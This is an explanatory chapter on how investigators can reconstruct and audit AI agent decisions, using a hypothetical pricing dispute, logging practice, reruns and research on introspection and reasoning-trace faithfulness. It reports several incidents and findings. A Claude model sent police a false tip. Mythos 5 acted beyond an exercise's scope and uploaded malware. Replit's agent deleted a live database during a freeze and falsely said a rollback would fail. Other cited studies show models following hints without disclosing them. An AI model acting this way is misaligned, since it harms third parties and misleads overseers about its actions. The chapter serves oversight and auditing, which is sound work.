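The software that runs an agent may also replace older parts of the context with a summary when the text grows too long. This happened twice in the Mythos 5 incident, which ran to about 1,880 actions. Someone reading the full transcript would see text that the model no longer had, so the log must include the summaries.

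Investigators should also ask for reasoning traces, whether or not the traces are faithful. If the provider showed Alder only summaries, or nothing, the full text may exist only at the provider or in an encrypted copy that Alder holds but cannot read. A phrase in a summary, such as "match Birch", could have come from the model that wrote the summary rather than from the trace.

The investigator also needs contracts, approvals, emails and support tickets, because the records above don't show who chose the pricing tool, who approved the instructions, or whether anyone read the warnings about the tool. Comparing the model's recommended prices with those Alder charged shows how often someone overrode the model, a figure the Third Circuit considered in the Atlantic City hotels case.

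### Versions and settings

Companies often request a model by a general name, which the provider can switch to a newer version at any time. Alder's log might show the same name in January and June even though two different models set the prices. Many providers also offer dated versions that are meant to stay fixed, and some return an identifier with each answer. But a provider may still change the surrounding software, such as a filter or a hidden instruction, without changing the identifier. The investigator should ask the provider for its deployment history and ask it to preserve any version it plans to retire.

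Version history can help the defence. If Alder and Birch use the same provider, a silent update could change how both shops set prices on the same day, with no contact between them. Plaintiffs might present the simultaneous change as evidence of a conspiracy. A deployment record showing an update that morning would offer an innocent explanation, though the investigator would still have to check that the new version prices differently.

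A firm can protect itself by sending the model the same few test prompts every day and storing the answers. If the model's answer to one of these prompts was about £22 until 9 April and about £25 from 10 April, something changed on the provider's side, even if no one announced it. Few firms will have done this before a dispute begins. Without these records, an auditor can compare similar nights before and after the suspected date, but this is weaker evidence because sales and competitors' prices will also have changed.

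The log should also include the temperature and any other setting that limits which tokens the software can draw. Some systems accept a seed, a number that starts the random draw from the same place each time. Neither a seed nor greedy decoding guarantees an identical answer. Computers round as they add, so the result of a long sum can vary slightly with the order of addition, which can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference occasionally changes a token, and every later token then follows from different text.

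### Data that nobody kept

Under zero data retention, a provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them, with exceptions that vary by provider and service. Alder can still save its own copies. If it does, the investigator loses only the provider's copy, which would have helped check that Alder hadn't edited its logs. If Alder kept nothing either, the text is gone, so nobody can rerun the decision.

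Data that a company has marked for deletion may survive for a while. Morrison Foerster's *Partial Compliance Is Not Compliance* describes contempt proceedings that the US Justice Department brought over an unnamed company's response to a search warrant. Some content had remained for about thirty days in a deletion queue that the company controlled, but its staff lacked suitable tools for finding and preserving it. A preservation request should therefore arrive early and explicitly mention deletion queues and backups.

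The department has since told prosecutors to look at record-keeping for AI in particular. On 3 December 2026 it announced guidance on judging the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI, which it now calls "Super Intelligence", or SI (Department of Justice, 2026). Robinson (2026) reports in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that Attorney General Todd Blanche wants prosecutors to consider whether the records "permit a reliable account" of what the AI system did and of what people did around it, including their instructions and decisions and any warnings. The guidance suggests asking whether independent staff can reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

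Blanche's memo gives zero data retention as an example of a choice that prosecutors should test for reasonableness, considering the risks of the use and whether the company kept other evidence. It does not prohibit the arrangement. Robinson notes that it is still unclear how prosecutors will treat companies that limit retention to comply with privacy law. Privacy law would be a plausible reason for a model that screens job applications, which are full of personal details, but a much weaker one for Alder's pricing prompts, which contain sales totals and the price of a bicycle light.

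Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the memo "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular record-keeping procedure. The memo states that "Using SI does not change the elements of an offense." A prosecutor would still have to prove an agreement between Alder and Birch, as the department's antitrust speech in May implied. Unexpected behaviour by a model does not by itself make a company criminally liable, but delegating a task to a model does not protect people who took part with the required state of mind.

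Missing logs are not proof of guilt. Blanche's memo allows prosecutors to find a company's controls deficient without treating that as proof of intent under most statutes. But prosecutors consider compliance programmes when they decide whether to charge a company, so a company that cannot explain what its agent did may lose credit. This gives companies a reason to keep records, although "reasonable" does not specify how much to keep or for how long. The memo concerns federal prosecutors, so a private plaintiff or a European authority must rely on its own powers to obtain records.

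### Actions across several organisations

An agent may leave traces in systems that its operator does not control. Robinson gives the example of an agent that changes the price in a supply contract, emails the other party and books the order overnight. The operator's log should contain the agent's requests, but the email service and the supplier have their own records of what arrived and when. An investigator has to match these records to the log by time, message number or wording, and the systems' clocks may not be in sync.

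Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes a real case of this kind. During an automated test, the company asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police form for tips. On 18 July the model submitted a false tip, which included the words "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area".

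Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's account, that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms. The web page contained the street that the model named, but no description of a suspect for anyone to match. The police then found the submission in their own records and a notification email in a spam folder, which independently confirmed that the tip had arrived and that nobody had acted on it.

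Anthropic concluded that the model "appears to have only been producing example content for the task". The submitted text alone can't confirm this interpretation. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) objects that, whatever the model was doing, the police received a first-person statement from an apparent witness. The objection is right about the model's conduct but doesn't refute Anthropic's explanation of why the model did it.

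The wording of the instructions matters a great deal in such cases. In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms but stop before the final step, and several times it submitted them anyway. A website's log would look much the same in both tests, so only the instructions show that Claude disobeyed in this one but had no clear rule to disobey in the earlier one.

Anthropic had the record of the tip from the start but took more than two months to find it. Novaknown dates the discovery to 28 September, 72 days after the submission, and explains that the company began reviewing old tests in July, starting with those on cybersecurity and ending with lower-risk ones. Novaknown and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) both report that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The company said it did so as soon as its technical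 review was complete, but the police called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic's earlier search, for its July disclosure of the security-test incidents, had also missed one. It covered about 141,000 transcripts that the company believed could have involved internet access, but left out a set that belonged in that group. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in that set, dating from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. When a company reports that it searched its logs and found nothing, an auditor should ask which logs it searched, how it chose them, and whether the method finds cases the company already knows about.

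Most of this account comes from the company that built and ran the model. In its October report, Anthropic also withheld the names of the affected organisations and some details, partly at their request. Outsiders can check the Philadelphia case better than the others because the police published their own account.

### Replaying a decision

With the original context, model version and settings, an investigator can run the decision again. Because of the random draw, a single rerun shows little. A better approach is to run it many times and report how often each output appears. Suppose 200 reruns of Alder's prompt from 14 June give these prices:

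| Price | Reruns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| £26 | 124 | 62% |
| £25 | 46 | 23% |
| £24 | 18 | 9% |
| £22 | 12 | 6% |

The logged price of £26 is the most common result, and the average is £25.35. Because 200 reruns are only a sample, the investigator should give a margin of error. For a share p in n reruns, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n)

which here gives 62% plus or minus 7 points, or about 55% to 69%. An expert witness could then testify that the model, given this text, returns £26 more often than not. It would be wrong to testify that the model had to return £26.

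The distribution also helps check the logs. Suppose they show no price of £22 on June's thirty nights, and the prompts were similar throughout. If the chance of £22 is 6% a night, the chance of thirty nights without it is 0.94³⁰, or about 16%, so its absence isn't suspicious. If £22 had appeared in 20% of reruns, the chance would be 0.8³⁰, or about one in 800. The investigator should then suspect that Alder supplied the wrong prompt, version or settings, or that someone removed or overrode the low prices.

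Detecting rare outputs takes more reruns. If an output never appears in 200 reruns, its true probability could still be as high as about 1.5%, which for a nightly decision means roughly five times a year. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a security exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute ran 43 times with Claude Mythos 5. The model took actions beyond the exercise's intended scope in nine runs, or 21%. At that rate, a tester who ran the exercise five times would have had about a 31% chance of seeing no such actions.

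A single logged run can also make a model look better than it is. In one of the incidents Anthropic assessed in September, an internal research model identified its target as a real system and stopped. When the researchers reran it from points in that transcript, it usually continued the attack, and they concluded that the good outcome may have been luck. Mythos 5 did upload malicious software to a public repository, but in reruns from just before it committed to that plan, it acted outside the exercise's boundaries only about 45% of the time.

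Replaying an agent is harder than replaying a single price. The outside world has changed since the original run, so something must stand in for the websites and people the agent dealt with. Anthropic used another Claude model to simulate their replies, and warns that this may produce unrepresentative behaviour. A rerun that starts partway through also includes the agent's earlier actions, which may encourage it to continue in the same way. When the output is text, someone must also decide which reruns count as misconduct. Anthropic used language models for most of this grading, and has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in the absolute rates of misconduct.

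Alder's case avoids most of these problems if the question concerns one night, because the log records Birch's price and the output is a number. A replay of January to June would be much less certain. If the rerun produced £22 where the log has £26, Birch might have responded differently the next day, so the investigator would also need a model of Birch.

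## Asking the model why it did it

An investigator who can replay the night of 14 June can also add a line after the price asking Alder's model why it chose £26. This takes little effort, and the model usually produces an answer. People also ask AI agents to explain their actions when something goes wrong, and a case from 2025 shows what the answers are like.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit when the agent deleted the project's live database. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a freeze that should have prevented any changes. When questioned, the agent wrote that it had run unauthorised commands, violated instructions to wait for human approval, and panicked when its queries came back empty. Lemkin wrote in a post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, that the agent also claimed to have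 destroyed every version of the database. It told him that a rollback to an earlier version would not work, but the rollback worked.

The agent made all of these statements in the same confident tone, but they differ in how they can be checked. A command log can confirm the deletion, and the conversation contains the instructions. The claim about the rollback proved false in practice. No log can confirm the panic, and "I panicked" is what a human engineer might well write after such a mistake.

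Lemkin's questions also invited a confession. He asked the agent to rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale and, as Goedecke notes in *Do not yell at the language model*, to write a grovelling apology letter to Replit's support team. Asking for an apology presupposes fault, so the agent would probably have written much the same letter if the real cause had been an ambiguous instruction or a bug in Replit's software.

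### Why the reasons sound right

Researchers can rarely compare a model's account with what happened inside it, but Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) does so for a simple sum. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and answered 95. The researchers used circuit tracing, which follows the internal signals that feed into an output, and found two pathways working in parallel. One estimated the answer at about 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

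When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it gave the method children learn at school: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. That method does produce 95, but it doesn't match the pathways the researchers had found. Nobody could have caught the discrepancy by checking the answer. Even a wrong answer might not have helped, because 85 could come from forgetting to carry the 1 or from a rough estimate that was ten too low.

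Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without that guidance. Its explanations therefore need not match its methods. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so the model may also carry digits in a part that the method missed. Even so, the model's explanation omits the pathways that the researchers found.

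Later training may widen the gap. Developers commonly adjust a model by rewarding the answers that people or other models prefer. A grader who reads "demand was strong" cannot see whether demand moved the price, so the grader rewards an explanation that reads well. Herrewijnen and colleagues also mention sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the user. An investigator who asks "Did you raise the price because of Birch?" may get a yes only because the question suggests it.

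People invent reasons too, which psychologists call confabulation. In a 1977 article, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. No shopper gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour with the same general theories that an onlooker would use. If so, comparing someone's account with an onlooker's can help test whether they have inside knowledge. Researchers have since tried this with language models.

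### Experiments on introspection

Within a single conversation, a model can still draw on some of its earlier activations, so a self-explanation could in principle report on them. It is hard to tell when it does, so Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, put something known into the activations and then asked the model about it.

Lindsey first recorded a model's activations for a prompt such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words. The resulting vector roughly represents dust. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" into it, added the vector to the activations at one layer, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identify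 the concept. The first requirement excludes cases where the model starts writing about dust and infers the injection from its own text.

Across 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never reported one. Injecting the same vectors before unrelated questions didn't produce more "yes" answers, so the vectors were not simply making the model more likely to say yes to any question.

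Most trials failed, however, some in odd ways. After an injection of "ocean", the model replied: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey thinks even the successful reports may have included confabulated details, such as how the thought felt. The model also did much worse when it wasn't told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept.

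Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to an auditor's problem. Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word, "bread", into the conversation as if it were the model's own reply, and the model called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the "bread" vector into the activations from before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model's later answer thus depended on earlier activations, contrary to Sarkar's view that self-explanations could not reflect them even in theory. It also means that someone with access to the activations can plant an apparent intention, which the model will then claim.

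In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Neither model reported an injection in any of the 80 control trials. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B detected 54% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 32%, but neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Of Qwen's wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". If the models had access to the content of an injection, their wrong guesses should at least resemble the right answer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it was, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do.

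Their control results should worry anyone who questions a model under unusual conditions. At one of the settings where detection worked best, Qwen answered yes less often to the control questions than to the real one, but it still said yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

Wording can make an even larger difference. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the early part of a conversation with a smaller Qwen model, stopped the injection, and then asked the model about it. With a plain question, the probability of a yes was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When they added a document explaining how a model might detect an injection, those probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. The same document lowered a Llama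 model's accuracy from 75% to 38%. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has no relevant information, and a prompt that improves one model's answers may make another's worse.

### The case against introspection

In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argued that these results show something less interesting than introspection. A model might detect that something is odd without detecting that the oddity is in its own activations. To separate the two, they added trials in which they left the activations alone and instead wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. They then asked the model to choose between interference with its "thoughts", manipulation of the text, and no interference.

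Llama 3.1 70B seemed good at detecting injections when it had only two options, but it also labelled many of the manipulated prompts as injections. It performed near chance with three options. Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish the two kinds of interference, and Qwen 2.5 72B seldom reported either. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, because nobody outside Anthropic can alter their activations.

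Singh and colleagues also re-examined earlier experiments in which researchers sorted sentences into groups according to a model's activations and found that the model could learn to predict the groups. They showed that a simple classifier could often predict the groups as well as the model did, using only the input words. When they scrambled the labels so that a sentence's meaning no longer indicated its group, the model's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always guessing the most common group.

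Singh and colleagues' other objection is about what counts as introspection. A language model uses its activations for everything it does, including deciding whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. They would reserve the word for a separate process that monitors the one doing the task, and they think behaviour alone can't show that such a process exists.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replied in September with *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*. They kept the text identical, injected a concept at one of ten places in it or nowhere, and asked three models to name the place. On average, the models named the right place in 44% to 66% of trials with an injection, compared with 10% for guessing, but one of them also named a place in more than a third of the trials without one. Zou and colleagues traced the reports to two small groups of attention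 heads, the units that carry out attention. One group affects whether the model reports a change, and the other affects which place it names.

Since the text never changed, the correct locations must have come from the activations. This is good evidence that some reports depend on internal states. It doesn't fully answer Singh and colleagues, because the models never had the option of naming the prompt as the cause. Zou and colleagues also kept only the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so the rates would be lower for concepts in general.

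An auditor can leave much of this dispute unresolved. The investigator wants to know whether Birch's price influenced Alder's model more than the wholesale cost did on an ordinary night, when nobody had injected a vector into the model. Noticing an injected vector is a different task, so even the most favourable of these experiments would not justify trusting the model's answer.

### Whether the explanations help anyone predict

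A more practical test of an explanation is whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Suppose a model rejects a job applicant and explains that she lacked experience. If that was the reason, the model should accept a similar applicant with more experience, and changing only the applicant's sex should make no difference. Someone who has read the explanation should predict these results better than someone who hasn't.

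Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a score, Normalized Simulatability Gain. They showed other models a question, the tested model's answer and a second question that differed in one or two details, and asked them to predict the tested model's second answer. Each predictor tried this with and without the explanation. The score is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

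where A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is their accuracy with it. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 points of error, so the score is 0.30. A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative score would mean that the explanations mislead on average.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. Every model scored above zero, from 11% to 37%. This is evidence that self-explanations are more than noise.

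They then ran a version of the onlooker test by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did better in every family of models, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For Claude models, the score was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with another model's. Roughly nine tenths of the benefit was therefore available from a model that had no inside knowledge and was only giving a sensible reason for the answer.

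The remaining advantage need not come from introspection either. In their summary of the study, Mayne and colleagues say that models may have learned facts about themselves during training. In some tests, the model also gave its explanation before its answer. An explanation that comes first can shape the answer, so the scores may make the explanations an investigator gets months later look better than they are.

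Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. An auditor looking for discrimination would have found nothing suspicious in the first explanation. In the income questions, though, changes to education were more likely than other changes to expose a misleading explanation, but changes to sex, race or age were not. A misleading explanation is therefore not good evidence that a model is hiding a bias.

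### Training models to explain themselves

If ordinary training rewards plausible explanations, developers could try rewarding accurate ones instead. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that inserts a factor into a prompt, checks whether the model's decision changes, and rewards the model for mentioning the factor only if the decision changed. In Alder's case, the model would earn a reward for naming Birch's price if adding that price changed its answer, and for leaving the price out otherwise.

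A model trained this way might only learn which explanations usually go with which questions. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues report evidence that models can learn more than this. They trained models on explanations of how other, similar models behaved, and the trained models often explained their own behaviour more accurately than the behaviour in the training examples. When further training changed what a model did, its explanations changed too, without new example explanations. The effect appeared only while the behaviour in the examples stayed close enough to the model's own.

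Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, report less encouraging results on whether models have inside knowledge of their own behaviour. They trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change the models' own responses, using thousands of edits whose effects they had measured. The predictions improved a great deal, even on kinds of prompts absent from the training data. But a second model trained on the same data about the first predicted the first model's behaviour equally well.

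This result may be compatible with the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found. The outsiders in their study had no special training on the model they were explaining, whereas those in Karvonen and colleagues' study did, and there the advantage vanished. That would make sense if much of a model's self-knowledge consists of facts about its habits that outsiders could learn by observing it. However, Karvonen and colleagues' study used only two small models, and Li and colleagues did find an advantage for self-explanation.

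Training models to give free-form reasons worked less well than training them to answer yes or no. Karvonen and colleagues found that free-form explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations' confident, specific claims were often wrong. If a provider says its model has had such training, an investigator should ask how often the model's explanations of pricing decisions proved correct.

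### Questioning a model usefully

The investigator should still interview the model, because an interview takes little effort and may suggest a cause that nobody had considered. The investigator should use the model version that set the price and put the question at the end of the original text, so that the model can at least draw on the same activations. Doing this in a copy is safer than doing it in a live system, because the question and answer become part of the context and may affect what an agent does next.

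Open questions should come first, since any mention of Birch may put Birch into the answer. Specific questions can follow, in several wordings, along with a decoy about something that couldn't have mattered. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn against treating a single run as definitive, so each question needs many runs. Suppose the investigator asks Alder's model each of these questions 50 times:

| Question | Answer counted | Runs out of 50 |
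|---|---|---|
| What determined this price? | Mentions demand | 47 |
| What determined this price? | Mentions Birch's price | 11 |
| Did Birch's price affect your answer? | Yes | 43 |
| Did the weather forecast affect your answer? | Yes | 31 |

Many of the 43 yeses about Birch may be mere agreement rather than confession, since the model also said yes 31 times about a weather forecast that wasn't in the prompt. The 11 unprompted mentions of Birch are more interesting. It would also help to show the same text to an unrelated model and ask it what determined the price. If that model mentions demand just as often, the 47 answers contain little that an outsider couldn't have inferred from the text.

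Repeating the question can expose an unstable answer, but a model can also give the same false answer every time. Claude, for example, might always say that it carried the 1. The investigator therefore has to turn each reason into a prediction and test it. If demand explains the £26, putting January's sales figures into the prompt should lower the price, and deleting Birch's price should leave it about the same. If the opposite happens, the reason the model gave in 47 of its 50 answers was wrong.

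The investigator should also test some factors that the model never mentions. Karvonen and colleagues studied a case in which Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code, stating that a function returned numbers from 2 to 9 when it returned 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 runs. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 runs.

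## Reading the reasoning a model wrote before it acted

Suppose Alder's logs for 14 June include the model's full reasoning trace, in which it reviews the day's sales and the wholesale cost, describes demand as steady, and settles on £26. This text could have affected the price, unlike an answer to a later question. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that when models think out loud, more of the relevant computation happens in ordinary language that people can read.

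A trace therefore deserves more attention than a self-explanation, but it isn't a log of the computation. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) calls it "a learned representation whose contents depend on the pressures that shape it". Training that rewards right answers favours whatever text leads to them, and that text can omit much of what influenced the answer.

### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test a trace by asking the model a multiple-choice question twice, first plainly and then with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model answers B the first time and C the second, the hint probably changed the answer, because the rest of the prompt is the same. The researchers then check whether the trace mentions the hint. If the trace contains only subject-matter reasons for C, it omits a probable cause of the answer. The comparison requires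 repeated runs because the model might sometimes switch from B to C without a hint.

Miles Turpin and three co-authors introduced this approach in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they biased prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority figure, and found that the bias changed the models' answers without appearing in their written reasoning.

Those models predated today's reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) repeated the test on two reasoning models. When a hint had affected the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. For a group of more troubling hints, including a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Anthropic also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers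 that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of their traces.

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, ran 9,154 trials on 11 models and reported in January that they mentioned hints only 20.7% of the time. That figure includes trials in which the model ignored the hint. In one, a tag marked a wrong definition of GDP as verified, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right definition without mentioning the tag. This is hard to call unfaithful, since the tag had no apparent effect on the answer. It is more useful to count the trials in which models followed a hint without mentioning it. From Mehta's counts, this happened in 382 of 3,819 trials, or 10%, when nobody had told the models to report hints.

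Mehta also ordered the models to look for hints and report them. In the main experiment, every response then mentioned one. But when Mehta gave the same order with questions that contained no hint, 68.2% of responses still counted as reporting one. The true rate of false reports may be lower, because Mehta detected reports by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", so a sentence like "I see no hint here" would count. In a separate comparison, the order lowered accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and raised the share of answers that followed the misleading hint from 29.5% to 53.2%. An investigator who adds a line to Alder's prompt demanding that the model disclose any influence from competitors may therefore get false disclosures and different prices.

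Acknowledgement rates also depend on the model and the classification method. Young tested 12 models with published weights and found that they acknowledged influential hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Young's keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers, so auditors have good reason to ask for the trace even when the answer includes an explanation.

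Most of these experiments put the hint in the question, but a pricing agent is more likely to receive its competitor's price through a tool call. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared these two placements in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, along with signs of what the user would like to hear. A trace counted only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer; mentioning the preference was not enough. All 15 models stated this decision less often when the same text arrived through a tool than when it was in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

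### Testing a cited reason

A trace may mention a factor that had little effect on the answer. This is especially worrying when the factor is a legal rule. A company might use a trace that cites its hiring policy as proof that the policy determined the model's answer.

In *Cited but Not Consulted* (October 2026), Sadhu, Arora and Seth tested whether a model's verdict depends on the legal authority it names by keeping the facts of a case the same and changing the authority in the question. In their example, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent. The model must say whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and name the law it relies on. In a separate run, the model answers the same question about Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. If its verdict depends on the article, it should find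 a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3.

Seven models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of responses across four sets of legal questions. After a swap, their verdicts changed much less consistently, in 30% to 76.7% of cases on human rights and US Supreme Court questions and in 43.3% to 50% on confidentiality agreements. Some of these changes were probably noise, because merely rewording a human rights question changed the verdict in 13.8% to 23.3% of cases.

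An unchanged verdict doesn't prove that a model ignored the law, because the same facts can violate both articles or neither. Sadhu and colleagues therefore picked out the 12 of 30 contract cases in which the right answers differed. A model that applied the contract correctly would have changed its verdict in all 12, but the models did so in only 50% to 66.7% of them. A model that kept its verdict in these cases may still have considered the clause and misapplied it. The samples were also small, so the differences between models are unreliable.

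In the fourth set of questions, the models had to choose the correct holding for an excerpt from a US court decision. Replacing the name of the cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe" changed their choice at most 21.7% of the time. This is weak evidence against the models, because the rest of the excerpt may have been enough to identify the holding, as it often would be for a lawyer.

The study does show that an authority's appearance in a trace is poor evidence that the verdict depended on it. Suppose Alder's hiring model rejects a woman and its trace cites a company rule requiring five years' experience. An auditor can delete the rule from the prompt and rerun the application many times. If the model rejects her just as often without it, the rule wasn't necessary for the rejection.

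### Omission, rationalisation and idle traces

A trace can mislead in several ways, which call for different tests. It can omit something that affected the answer, although the reasoning it does contain may also have contributed. It can be a rationalisation, where the model in effect settles on an answer first and then writes a trace that justifies it. It can also play no causal part, so that the answer would have been the same whatever the trace contained. A trace of this last kind can still be accurate, as when a model correctly writes out an easy sum that it could have done without writing anything.

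In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) showed that a reasoning trace can reflect a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. They collected traces in which a model had followed a professor's wrong suggestion without mentioning it, copied the opening sentences of each trace into a prompt that didn't contain the suggestion, and let the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model arrived at the professor's answer. The increase was usually gradual, so the hint had evidently influenced many small steps in the reasoning. One sign of this was that the word "Wait", which often marks a model reconsidering, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

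Macar and colleagues had a small model assess résumés for an IT job, changing only the name to suggest a different sex or ethnicity. Reasoning traces almost never mention such biases. But the name affected which ordinary considerations the model raised, and some of these, such as being overqualified, made rejection more likely. An auditor could therefore compare several hundred traces for each group. If "overqualified" appears much more often for women than for men with the same résumé, the traces together are evidence of bias, even though no single trace reveals it.

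The auditor can test for rationalisation by making the model answer without a trace. Suppose Alder's model returns £26 in 62% of runs with a trace and 60% of runs without one. The model could have chosen the price before it began writing the trace, although it might still have used the trace on the night in question. If it returns £26 in only 1% of runs without a trace, rationalisation is unlikely.

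Testing whether a trace is idle means changing the trace itself. One way, described in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), is to insert a hint into the trace, let the model continue, and compare its answers with those from untouched runs. But an expert who pastes a line into Alder's trace and sees no change in the price hasn't shown that the trace was idle. Macar and colleagues found that sentences they wrote themselves, or took from other traces, had small effects, partly because the model often ignored or overrode them. Sentences that the model had generated at that same point had much larger effects.

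### Tasks that need written reasoning

The questions in hint experiments are often easy enough for a model to answer without writing out its reasoning, and Anthropic acknowledges this about its own. Defenders of reasoning traces reply that if a harder task requires a model to write out the steps to reach an answer, the model can't have settled on that answer beforehand, and the trace must contain at least some of the work. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues found that sufficiently difficult tasks force models to reveal their reasoning.

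This is a good argument, but in October 2026 Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, identified a gap in it. A model may need a trace to solve a problem without needing it to take a particular factor into account. They asked models to diagnose thyroid conditions from patient records, and looked at cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a trace. They then removed one fact from the record, such as the patient's sex, and measured how much less often the model got the diagnosis right. The share of right answers that must have owed something to that fact is at least

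R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

where p₁ is the rate of right answers with the fact in the record and p₀ is the rate without it. If the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, R is 0.2, or one right answer in five.

For one small model, Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the right answers, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never gave either as a reason. Rationalisation can't explain this, since the model could hardly ever reach these diagnoses without a trace. To check whether the model considered sex only at the end, Bürger and colleagues inserted it just after the trace had settled on an answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect, so most of the influence had passed through the trace, as it did with the professor's hint.

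Bürger and colleagues suspect that traces become reliable when the factor requires long reasoning. They haven't tested this, but it seems plausible. Alder's model would probably have to write down a plan to undercut Birch for a week and then return to £26, but it could shift its price slightly towards Birch's without writing anything.

The reply may also become weaker as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra can do many more tasks without writing a reasoning trace than earlier models could. OpenAI also had a second model read Astra's traces and answer questions about what Astra had done, and scored this monitor on both catching real cases and clearing innocent ones. For most trace lengths, the monitor scored lower on Astra's traces than on those of the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

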